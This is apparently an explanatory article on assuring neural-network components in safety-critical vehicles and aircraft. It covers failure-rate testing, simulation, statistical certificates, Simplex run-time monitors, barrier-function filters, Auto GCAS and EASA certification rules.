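### Counting failure-free hours

The alternative to a proof is to run the system and count failures. Suppose failures occur independently at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is then e^(−rn). This falls to 5 per cent when

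rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

After n hours without failure, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n per hour, because at any higher rate such a run would have had at most a 5 per cent chance. By the same rule, the drone's thousand flights without failure would support a claim of fewer than about three failures per thousand flights, which is weak assurance for flights over a city. A single failure during the test raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

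Applied to the failure rates that aviation allows, the rule gives:

| Allowed rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One system, running non-stop | 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

Direct testing is practical for minor failures but not for catastrophic ones, and road vehicles fall in between. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari et al., 2024) gives the example of a car that must have fewer than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. A thousand cars could show this in about four months of continuous driving if none had an accident. But this would put unverified cars on the road for a long time, as Leahy and colleagues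 point out. The calculation also assumes that the test conditions match those in service and that nobody changes the software during the test.

### Simulation and the search for rare failures

Simulation removes the danger and much of the waiting. Ten thousand simulated drones running at a hundred times real speed would log a million flight hours every hour and reach three billion in about four months. But the bound would then apply to a simulated drone in a simulated city. Programmers can include only the hazards they know about, and Leahy and colleagues note that nobody can model the unknown parts of an environment. Replaying identical scenes to a frozen network adds no evidence, so the hours count only if the scenes vary as they would in service.

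Since most simulated flights are uneventful, engineers try to concentrate on the dangerous ones, for example by having an optimisation program vary the wind, light and traffic to bring the drone as close as possible to an obstacle. This often finds failures quickly, but it doesn't give a failure rate, and an unsuccessful search is weak evidence of safety. Results from VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools, show how much easier it is to find a violation than to prove there is none. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, found 1,007 violations but only 544 proofs, while the winner found 1,182 violations and 1,982 proofs.

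Importance sampling does produce a failure rate. If violent gusts occur on one flight in a million and a drone crashes in one gust out of a hundred, there will be about one crash per 100 million flights. With ordinary simulation, engineers would need hundreds of millions of flights to see a few crashes. If they instead simulate 10,000 flights that all have gusts, they will see about 100 crashes, and they can multiply this 1 per cent crash rate by the one-in-a-million frequency of gusts to get the overall rate. The result is only as accurate as the gust frequency, which has to come from weather records. If gusts between tall buildings are ten times as common as in the records, crashes will also be ten times as common as estimated.

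A third technique, called splitting, divides a rare failure into more likely stages. For example, one flight in ten might come within 50 metres of an obstacle, and one in ten of those might come within 30 metres. Nine such stages give a failure probability of one in a billion, and engineers can estimate each stage's probability with a few thousand simulations that start where the previous stage ended. This works for failures that develop gradually. If a network misreads a picture because it is slightly darker, the failure may come without warning, which leaves no intermediate stage to start from.

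These techniques can make it computationally feasible to estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion, but none of them makes the simulator more like the real city.

### A proposal for statistical certificates

Levy and Perl want regulators to approve AI systems based on sampling. An authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise, that the system must withstand. The developer would then use two existing tools to check whether the network meets the limit, without needing access to its weights. This division of responsibility is sensible because how much risk to accept is a political question, and the authority would have to publish its answer.

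The first tool, RoMA, makes many copies of one image, each randomly altered. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses the tail of the curve to calculate how often confidence in a wrong answer would cross a set threshold. The second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a sample of images in one category, such as pedestrians, then averages the results and adds a margin of error.

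The bell curve allows a small sample to support a tiny probability. On that curve, a value more than six standard deviations above the mean has a probability of about one in a billion. A thousand copies whose scores average six standard deviations below the threshold would therefore seem to meet aviation's strictest target, even though none came near it. A test for normality can check the curve only where there are data. If one copy in a million caused an abrupt error, a thousand samples would miss it 99.9 per cent of the time, and the calculated one in a billion would be a thousand times too low. Levy and Perl concede that sampling could miss a narrow weakness and lead to the approval of an unsafe system.

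RoMA's estimates for ACAS Xu networks were within 1 per cent of exact counts and took under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours. This accuracy is useful for moderate failure rates. But if "1 per cent" means one percentage point, as in a similar test on language models, the error could be ten million times larger than a target failure rate of one in a billion.

The margin of error is a bigger obstacle. gRoMA calculates it with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent samples is likely to stray from the true value. Levy and Perl say that developers can use it to work out in advance how many samples they need for one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence, but they don't give the number. A margin that small requires

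n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

At a million images per second, testing as many images as Hoeffding's inequality requires would take about 73,000 years. The 3/n rule, adjusted to 99 per cent confidence, requires only 4.6 billion images without an error. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many more because it does not account for how rare the failures are.

Faster computers would not correct wrong assumptions about inputs. Levy and Perl's main example is emergency braking in cars. They add up the probabilities of failure from glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, each weighted by how often the car encounters it. If glare is twice as common as they assume, its contribution doubles, and any condition missing from the list adds nothing to the total. Leahy and colleagues warn that assumptions about the distribution of data in such systems "will very likely be wrong". gRoMA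 also samples only images that the network already classifies correctly, so a network that overlooks one pedestrian in 20 on clear pictures could still pass. The tools measure a rate per image, but the target is per hour, and a camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 in an hour. The braking example includes no measured results, so it doesn't show that any real network would qualify.

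### Nobody can write a formula for "pedestrian"

Proofs and tests both need a requirement to check against. Writing one is fairly easy for ACAS Xu because its inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, so an engineer can write a rule about an aircraft that is close and straight ahead. When the inputs are camera images, nobody can write such a rule for a pedestrian or a power line. Leahy and colleagues consider the rule that a vehicle should stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian it sees. To check it, engineers have to connect what the sensors pick up, what the vehicle decides and how it brakes. They describe these in different terms, and reasoning across all of them remains difficult.

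Researchers usually check local robustness instead. They take a photograph that a person has labelled and require the network to give the same label to every image that differs from it only slightly. They don't need to define a pedestrian, because the person has already recognised one. But if that pedestrian takes a step to the left, many pixels change by far more than one brightness level, and the check no longer covers the new picture. If the label is wrong, a proof of local robustness only shows that the network gives the same wrong label to all the similar images.

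Another approach is to use a generator network to produce the images. In one VNN-COMP set, the generator produces a road scene from a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance to the vehicle in the image. The verifier has only these five inputs to handle, and it checks whether the estimate matches the input distance. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 problems, finding violations in 12 and proofs for 8. Each proof covers every image the generator can produce within the input region being checked, including unlabelled ones, but not real scenes that the generator cannot produce.

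Statistical testing needs no formula, because people can label the test images one at a time, but it still requires a maximum acceptable error rate for the network.

### From a safety target to a miss rate

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives such a number for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. Pilots look out for these signs themselves, so safety engineers class a failed warning as minor and allow one per 1,000 flight hours. They use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, to assign part of this allowance to missed signs. Pai then adjusts for the two signs an average flight encounters and arrives at a limit of one missed sign in 5,000.

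The network has time to examine 12 images before the aircraft must brake. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them, so it fails if the network misses seven or more. If each image has the same probability p of a miss, independently of the others, the binomial formula gives

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. With p = 0.1, the system misses about one sign in 20,000, well within the limit, which it would reach at p ≈ 0.124. Pai therefore requires the network to miss no more than 10 per cent of images. A demanding target for the system has turned into a fairly modest one for the network.

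Most of this improvement comes from assuming that the network's misses are independent. Twelve pictures taken within seconds show the same sign in the same light, and if snow covers the sign, the network will probably miss it in all of them. In the extreme case, where the network detects a sign in every image or in none, a 10 per cent miss rate means one missed sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. The formula that assumes independence also implies that a network that misses 2 per cent of images would fail less than once in a billion signs, but that figure is not acceptable evidence about a catastrophic hazard because it rests on the same assumption.

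Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but assumes independence only to set the requirements and says testers must check them with realistic, correlated data. This is reasonable as long as they test the limit for whole signs as well as the limit for single images, because a network can meet the single-image limit and still fail the whole-sign limit. By the 3/n rule, testing the whole-sign limit would take about 15,000 separate approaches to signs without a miss. Pai calculates that estimating the miss rate per image would take 26,393 independent images, which a few long videos could not supply. Both numbers look achievable for this minor hazard, but they would grow quickly for a more serious one.

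The derivation assumes that the camera works and that no other objects resemble the sign. It also leaves out false detections, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic. Leahy and colleagues call for research on how to verify that a safety target has been translated correctly and completely into requirements for each component.

### The network and the loop around it

Most of the proofs described so far are open-loop, meaning they concern the network's output for a given set of inputs. In a closed loop, the network controls a moving system, so each output affects the next input.

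The drone's route-keeping network steers back towards the route from every position between 0.1 and 2.5 metres on either side, and a verifier could prove this. Suppose each command moves the drone sideways by three metres times the steering value before the next command. A drone that starts 1 metre to the right of the route ends up 1.2 metres to the left, then 1.3 metres to the right, then 1.1 metres to the left, and it keeps swinging. Every command is in the correct direction, so a proof about steering direction cannot reveal the fault, which is in how the network and the drone's movement combine.

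To check the loop, a tool can start with a set of possible positions, bound the network's commands over that set, and use the equations of motion to bound where the drone could be one step later. It then repeats this from the new set. Each round adds slack, like the loose bound of 0.4 in the worked example, and the slack can build up until the bounds are too loose to be useful.

Engineers can sometimes avoid this by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that falls at every step until the system settles. A proof that it always falls in one step also covers all later steps. VNN-COMP includes 80 problems of this kind about a quadrotor drone simplified to two dimensions. The top two tools solved all 80, proving 68 and finding violations in 12, while no other tool solved more than nine. To keep the problems manageable, the benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion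 with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. The proofs therefore apply to a real quadrotor only as far as that imitation is accurate.

In such problems, a handful of numbers describe the drone's state. If the controller relies on a camera, the tool also has to predict what the camera would record from each new position, which is practical only with generated images. Researchers have tried this for a taxiing aircraft, but their proofs apply to an aircraft whose controller receives generated images rather than camera images of the real runway.

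## Run-time monitors and backup controllers

Engineers who cannot prove that a network is safe can try to prove that a simpler mechanism will contain its mistakes. For example, a network might fly the parcel drone between buildings while a small conventional program checks each command and makes the drone stop and hover before it gets too close to a wall. The proof has to cover the small program, the hovering and the drone's motion, but not the network. Engineers call this run-time assurance because the program checks commands while the system operates.

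### The Simplex architecture

The standard arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces from a 2001 paper by Lui Sha to later use in flight control and spacecraft. A high-performance controller, which need not be verified, normally runs the system. A monitor checks the system's state, and a switching rule determines when a simpler, verified backup controller takes over. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each use.

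The rule depends on the safe region, which is the set of states from which the backup can still avoid harm. This region is smaller than the set of states in which no harm has happened yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time.

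Before passing on a command, the monitor predicts the state it would lead to. If that state is inside the safe region, the command goes through. If not, the backup controller issues a command that keeps the system inside the region. A system that starts in the safe region therefore never leaves it, whatever the network does, provided that the monitor's predictions are right.

This argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so developers can replace the network without repeating the proof. That also makes monitors attractive for systems that adapt in service. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex for vehicles that use large language models and similar systems, which are much too large for current verifiers.

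### When the brakes must take over

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The backup brakes at 6 m/s², but the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond. The car needs

15 × 0.2 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 3 + 18.75 = 21.75 m

to stop, so the backup must act when the obstacle is still 21.75 metres away. If the true distance may be up to 10 per cent shorter than the measured one, the backup must act at a measured distance of 21.75 / 0.9, or about 24.2 metres.

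The assumption about the brakes matters more than the sensor error:

| Assumed braking | Exact distance sensor | True distance up to 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² (dry road) | 21.75 m | 24.2 m |
| 4 m/s² (wet road) | 31.1 m | 34.6 m |
| 2 m/s² (snow) | 59.3 m | 65.8 m |

If the designers assume a dry road, their guarantee fails in the rain, but assuming a wet road may make the car hard to use. At this speed, a driver who keeps a two-second gap is 30 metres behind the car in front, so a monitor that treated every obstacle as stationary would brake in ordinary traffic.

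Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tested a run-time monitor in a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, while the monitor, a conventional program, searched lidar (laser range finder) data for obstacles and braked if the network had missed one. To imitate a miss, the researchers replayed commands the network had given on an empty road. With an obstacle in its lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without the monitor and in none of the runs with it.

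The researchers then put the obstacle in the next lane, where it was harmless. The unmonitored car finished all ten runs, but the monitored car only one. They then let the monitor use the network's estimate of the lane boundaries. With this change, the monitor mostly just released the accelerator for obstacles in the next lane, and the car finished seven runs.

Another way to reduce unnecessary stops is to report the missed obstacle to the route-planning software and brake only if the new plan is also unsafe. In a different simulator, whose planner could accept such reports, the car got past an obstacle in its own lane and finished 29 of 39 runs. This method works only if the planner reacts before the car comes within braking distance of the obstacle.

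### Changing a command as little as possible

Switching to full braking is abrupt, and repeated switching can wear out the equipment. A safety filter instead changes each command only as much as safety requires. Its designers choose a quantity h that measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter allows only commands that satisfy the control barrier condition:

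dh/dt ≥ −γh

The margin h may shrink no faster than a fixed multiple, γ, of its current size, so it may not shrink at all when it reaches zero. If there is always an available command that satisfies this condition, h is a control barrier function. The filter picks the allowed command closest to the network's output.

For the car, ignoring the delay, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance. With γ set to 1 per second, the condition at 15 m/s requires braking of at least 6 × (1 − h/15) m/s²:

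| Distance to obstacle | Margin h | Least braking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 33.75 m | 15 m | None |
| 26.25 m | 7.5 m | 3 m/s² |
| 18.75 m | 0 | 6 m/s² |

If the network commands braking of 2 m/s² at 26.25 metres, the filter raises it to 3 m/s², but it leaves a command of 4 m/s² unchanged. The filter intervenes earlier and more gently than a Simplex monitor, which would do nothing until 18.75 metres and then brake fully. With a larger γ, the filter intervenes later and more sharply.

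Hobbs and colleagues describe a filter of this kind at the Robotarium, a laboratory whose users submit their own control programs over the internet. The filter keeps the robots from colliding, so the staff don't have to verify each program. The robots' motion is simple enough for engineers to work out the safe region in advance. For systems with many variables, this calculation can be intractable or give a region so small that the filter intervenes constantly.

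### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

A monitor can avoid calculating the whole safe region by simulating the backup controller from the current state. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began installing on F-16 fighters in 2014, works this way. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5g. If that path comes too close to the terrain on a stored map, the system flies the manoeuvre.

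In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g over Arizona. His aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This ranking makes sense because pilots can turn the system off, and one said a single false pull-up would probably lead them to do so. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on when they pulled up, the designers decided the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained for a recovery, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

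Auto GCAS is good evidence that the arrangement can work in service, but it is designed to avoid the ground, which doesn't move and which engineers can map beforehand. The drone's monitor would have to detect cranes, cables and other drones itself.

Simulation can also remove the need to verify the backup in advance. In this version, the monitor checks each new backup plan and stores the last one that passed. If the next plan fails the check, the system follows the stored plan to a safe state. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that this arrangement is safe. They applied it to groups of F-16s flown by neural networks, and the aircraft avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

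### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution monitors check the network's input instead of the vehicle's position and speed, and raise an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. A simple one records how strongly the network's neurons respond to each training image, then measures how far the response to a new image is from the closest recorded ones. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the backup takes over. The warehouse smoke might trigger the alarm even though nobody listed it among the drone's operating conditions.

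Such a monitor can give a false alarm on a familiar input or miss an unfamiliar one, and changing the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other. The right balance depends on the use. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a lift door should almost never miss a person standing in its way, and that people can take the stairs if it gives too many false alarms.

False alarms are a particular problem when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor catches 95 per cent of these but raises an alarm on 1 per cent of familiar images. A million images would produce 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. At ten images a second, the drone would have a false alarm about every ten seconds. Engineers could require several alarms in a row, but that helps less if the cause of a false alarm persists from one image to the next.

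The rate of missed detections is harder to establish, because testers can measure it only on the kinds of unfamiliar images they thought to collect. Familiar inputs can also produce errors. For example, a monitor might well accept the slightly darkened picture that made a driving network steer into a guardrail. These monitors can catch some failures that nobody anticipated, but they are a weak basis for a proof.

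### Networks with a table of their errors

For a few networks, developers can list every error in advance. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, did this in their August 2026 study of "safety nets". A safety net first looks up each input in its table of errors and uses a network only if the input isn't listed.

They built safety nets for two simplified, open-source collision-avoidance systems, HCAS and VCAS:

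| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for lookup table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system gives the correct advice for every input checked. A worse network would only make the table longer. But the guarantee applies only to a grid of inputs, and real measurements fall between the grid points. The system rounds them to the nearest point, which may not give the best advice for the exact situation. An earlier design by other researchers covered the space between the points by running a verifier on whole boxes of inputs.

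Christensen and colleagues compare their totals of 4.76 MiB for HCAS and 222.83 MiB for VCAS with the 4 GiB or more that a version of ACAS X, the full collision-avoidance system, would need using tables alone. They conclude that safety nets would fit on current aircraft computers. But the 4 GiB table covers far more situations than these reduced systems do. HCAS, for example, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. A plain list of the correct advice, at one byte per input, would take only about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety nets. The study therefore demonstrates the guarantee but does not yet show a saving in memory. The researchers propose a more compact table format that would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB, though they expect a full-scale system to be considerably larger than their prototypes.

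The method works only if developers know the right answer for every possible input. They have these answers for collision-avoidance tables, but nobody has them for camera images.

### The aviation standard

The international standards organisation ASTM published F3269, a standard for run-time assurance, as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017). It covered only unmanned aircraft and offered guidance on the evidence that an applicant could give an aviation authority. Its replacement, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), no longer has that restriction in its title. It presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for complex functions not developed to the usual aerospace standards. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) had already applied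 the 2017 version to learned components by treating them as the complex function.

The demanding assurance work shifts from the network to the components around it. ASTM requires the run-time assurance components to meet the assurance level that the safety assessment sets. If a failure of the monitor or backup controller could be catastrophic, its software would presumably need level A.

The standard also allows for several backups, such as one that keeps the aircraft from hitting the ground and another that keeps it out of a no-fly zone. These can conflict if the only way to avoid a hill is to enter the zone. Hobbs and colleagues describe an experimental system that deals with the most urgent danger first and may therefore break the other limit. Designing one backup that accounts for all the limits together can give better results, but it costs more and takes longer.

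The quality of the network still matters when it has a monitor. Suppose the network gets the drone into danger once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor or backup fails on one in 1,000 of those occasions. If these failures are independent, the drone will have one accident per million hours, which is a thousand times the rate that aviation allows for catastrophic failures. Hobbs and colleagues put the reliability of Auto GCAS at 98 per cent. If this means that it prevents 98 of every 100 crashes it should, it is very valuable to fighter pilots. But to meet the target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a controller relying on it could get into danger no more than once in 20 million hours.

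### Shared faults and missing fallbacks

The calculation for the drone assumed that the monitor and the network fail independently, but both may depend on the same faulty perception. If one program processes the camera images for both, an error in that program can hide an obstacle from both. Bansal and colleagues prove that a monitor loses its guarantee if it uses information from a component that also feeds the part it checks.

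Their own monitor detects obstacles separately, but the improved version takes lane boundaries from the network. They argue that this is justified because lane detection and obstacle detection are independent. That is questionable, because both outputs come from one network that reads the same camera and lidar, so glare could plausibly disrupt both. Their analysis shows that if both fail, a crash can be more likely with the improved monitor than with the original. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles don't move towards the car.

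Using different designs for the monitor and the network reduces this risk. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where design diversity is the established defence against software faults shared by identical copies.

A backup that acts on false information can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. If the navigation system is faulty, Auto GCAS could roll an aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore designed it to check the systems it relies on and stay inactive if one has failed. The 737 MAX crashes show the same danger, although MCAS was not a monitor of this kind.

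Some situations have no safe fallback. A car can usually stop safely, but not on a railway crossing. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its backup controller might fly it in circles, and a spacecraft's backup controller might move it to a safe orbit. But circling uses fuel, and a drone with an almost empty battery above a crowded street may have nowhere safe to land. If so, the drone is outside the safe region and the proof no longer applies.

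For other tasks, the monitor would have to solve the same problem as the network. For example, to check whether a network has missed a No Entry sign, a monitor would need its own way of finding the sign, such as a map of the airport.

### Checking the monitor

The monitor needs verification too, and so would any second monitor added to check it. Supporters of Simplex rely on a monitor and backup simple enough to verify by conventional means. Even a simple monitor and backup add cost, parts that can fail and openings for attackers. Hobbs and colleagues therefore advise against run-time assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job.

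Even a simple monitor can go wrong when software translates it into the code that runs on the vehicle. NASA uses a language called Copilot to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. An engineer describes the condition to check, such as an average temperature below 18 °C, and Copilot generates a program in the C programming language. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that tries to prove that, for any sequence of inputs, the C program raises the same alarms at the same steps as the original monitor. It also checks that the C program either cannot crash or crashes only where the original would.

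The tool checks each translation separately, which is much easier than proving that Copilot will always translate correctly. The team built it in just under a year. When they ran it on Copilot's test examples, they found several bugs, including memory errors and incorrect C code. In one case, a function returned 1 for an input of zero when it should have returned 0. Copilot's developers have since fixed these bugs.

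Scott and colleagues note that the monitor still needs validation. Every such proof could hold for the car's monitor even if its braking figure of 6 m/s² is too high for an icy road.

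## Certification of systems with learned components

The company needs an aviation authority's permission to fly the parcel drone over a city, even if there is a proof that a monitor keeps the drone away from walls. The authority bases its decision on the whole system in a particular use, including the network, the monitor, the drone, the people who operate it and the company that maintains it.

EASA has suggested questions for authorities to ask an applicant. Verification can answer some of them, such as whether the model performs its intended function well enough. Others go beyond verification, such as what the system should not be used for, whether the human role is realistic when something goes wrong, and how the operator will notice that performance is getting worse. EASA also wants authorities to ask themselves whether they have the expertise and access to judge the answers.

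A thoroughly verified system can fail to qualify for certification. The safety nets of Christensen and colleagues give the right collision-avoidance advice for every input checked. But wrong advice could be catastrophic, so the software would probably need assurance level A or B, and EASA does not yet accept learned components at those levels. A certified system can also be unsafe, as the 737 MAX was, even though its software met its requirements.

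### Approval by process and approval by argument

An authority can reach its decision in two ways. In the first, which DO-178C largely follows, the rules set out objectives, steps and records, and the applicant shows that it has completed them. In the second, the applicant writes an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use, and the authority judges whether the argument and its evidence are convincing.

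Anything that weakens or invalidates a claim in such an argument is called a defeater. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, give the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is that the wind may change abruptly higher up. For the parcel drone, with invented figures, a small assurance case around this claim might look like this:

| Part | Content |
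|---|---|
| Claim | The drone can fly its route safely in the current wind |
| Evidence | A gauge at the launch pad shows 6 m/s, and in 200 test flights the drone kept to its route in winds of up to 12 m/s |
| Defeater | The wind at rooftop height may be much stronger than at the launch pad |
| Response | Measure the wind at the planned height as well, and cancel the flight if it exceeds 12 m/s |
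| Remaining doubt | Gusts between two buildings may be stronger than anything the company measured |

The defeater is that the gauge is in the wrong place, so the claim doesn't follow from the evidence, even if the gauge is accurate and the test flights are genuine. An inspector who checked only the gauge's calibration and the flight logs would miss this.

Gohar and colleagues propose recording each defeater on a standard card that lists who raised it, which version of the system it concerned, how the developers responded and what risk remains. Without this record, a later reviewer cannot tell why someone dismissed an objection. They derived 16 criteria for the card from 46 papers and tried it in two case studies. The case studies show that the card is usable, but not that it leads to sounder decisions.

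Aviation has its own version of approval by argument, the Overarching Properties, which Luettig and colleagues describe. A working group with NASA and the FAA developed them. The applicant has to argue that the system has three properties, and chooses the evidence for each. "Intent" means that the behaviour the developers defined is the behaviour people want. "Correctness" means that the system behaves as defined in foreseeable conditions. "Innocuity" means that anything else in the system does no unacceptable harm. Innocuity is particularly hard to argue for a neural network, since nobody can identify and remove the part that does something unrequested.

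### The W-shaped process

EASA's learning assurance keeps the first approach but shifts its focus towards the data and the learning process. Aviation Today (2021) reported that EASA argued for this shift and saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a model trained on samples would also perform adequately on new data.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the system's requirements to code, and the right side runs up through tests of ever larger parts to the whole system. EASA adds a second V for data and training, and the two together form a W. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe what EASA expects along the way. The last column applies it to a network that detects cables for the drone:

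| Step | What the developer must deliver | Cable detection |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Required performance and the operational design domain | A maximum miss rate at 50 metres, with ranges for light, weather and cable thickness |
| Data management | Requirements for the data, then labelled and checked data in separate sets for training, validation and testing | Enough pictures of every listed kind of cable and sky |
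| Training | A choice of model and performance measures, and records linking each version to its data and training run | A log from which an auditor can tell which pictures the network learned from |
| Verification of the trained model | Results on independent data, a numerical bound on generalisation, and evidence of robustness | Miss rates on new pictures, including blurred and noisy ones |
| Implementation | A record of every change needed to run the model on the aircraft, with evidence that none makes it worse | Rounding the weights so that the network fits the drone's processor |
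| Verification of the deployed model | Tests on the real hardware, then of the whole system against its requirements | Flights towards real cables |

The data step partly replaces the detailed requirements that a network lacks. If the developers list crane cables and grey skies as conditions, a reviewer can look for pictures that combine them and notice that there are none. The step doesn't help the reviewer find this gap if nobody lists crane cables.

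EASA's latest draft calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the draft's opening chapters. Developers cannot trace an output to a requirement, but they can show that it occurred in conditions they had declared. This link is much weaker, because it shows that the developers expected the conditions but not that the output was right.

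The bound on generalisation is a limit on how much worse the model could do on new data than in tests. Suppose the network misses the cable in 1 per cent of 10,000 independent test pictures. By Hoeffding's inequality, the developers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its true miss rate is at most

0.01 + √(ln(20) / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 per cent. The calculation is easy, but the bound doesn't apply if the company tested in summer and flies in winter. EASA's MLEAP research project studied practical methods for this problem, and also for judging whether data are complete and models robust. Safety nets need no such bound within their grid, since Christensen and colleagues checked every point in it.

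The implementation step exists because developers train networks on powerful computers and then run them on much smaller ones. A developer who wants credit for the training process has to qualify the training tools, or show that they are reliable enough. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers applicants to rely on those tools as little as possible and focus on the frozen model. That seems sensible, since a fault in the training software matters only if it affects the model, and inspectors can test the model.

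### Criticality and AI Levels

EASA adjusts its demands on two scales. One is the assurance level, from A to D, as for conventional software. The other is the AI Level, which reflects how much authority people hand over:

| AI Level | Role of the AI | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | No direct contact with the AI |
| 1A and 1B | Supports a person's perception (1A) or choice of action (1B) | Make every decision |
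| 2A and 2B | Acts automatically, in cooperation (2A) or as a teammate with shared goals (2B) | Oversee it and can override it |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Step in from a distance when alerted |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | None during operation |

A system's AI level and its criticality are independent. Luettig and colleagues put their lamp-recognition system at AI Level 3B because no crew member interacts with it, but the version for cabin lighting needs only level D. Conversely, a Level 1 system that advises a pilot during a near-collision could be highly critical.

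At level D, EASA drops some of the harder objectives, including the numerical bound on generalisation. At the highest levels, people independent of the developers must check that certain objectives are met. But Luettig and colleagues found that most objectives apply at every level, which could make a simple application expensive to approve.

The AI Level mainly affects the requirements that concern people. At Levels 1 and 2, somebody has to understand the output well enough to use or overrule it, so explanations for the crew are especially important. At Level 3, there may be nobody to receive explanations. EASA's draft would then require either remote oversight, in which a person responds to alerts, or "delegated oversight", in which an independent system imitates a human supervisor. Delegated oversight resembles a run-time monitor and would presumably share its weaknesses, such as relying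 on the same faulty sensors as the system it supervises.

For now, EASA accepts learned components only up to level C, and only if developers train them with labelled examples before deployment. Being a small part of a larger system does not lower a network's required level. According to mefby, the latest draft would relax the rules slightly: an AI system's required level could drop by one if the system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

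There is a reasonable case for accepting weaker assurance than level B, because a system that prevents ten accidents for every one it causes does no good if the cost of level B evidence keeps it off aircraft. However, somebody has to estimate those numbers beforehand, and weaker assurance makes the estimate of accidents caused less certain.

### The state of the rules in December 2026

Neither EASA nor the FAA has yet adopted detailed, binding rules for learned components in aircraft. Both work with individual applicants in the meantime.

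| Document | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 (March 2024) | AI Levels 1 and 2 | Published, not binding |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 (November 2025) | AI Levels 1 and 2 | Proposed rules; responses to comments pending in September 2026 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 (June 2026) | Adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Consultation closed in August 2026 |
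| ED-324/ARP6983 | Supervised learning before deployment, up to level C | Draft; publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
| FAA roadmap (2024) | General principles | Published, without detailed certification rules |

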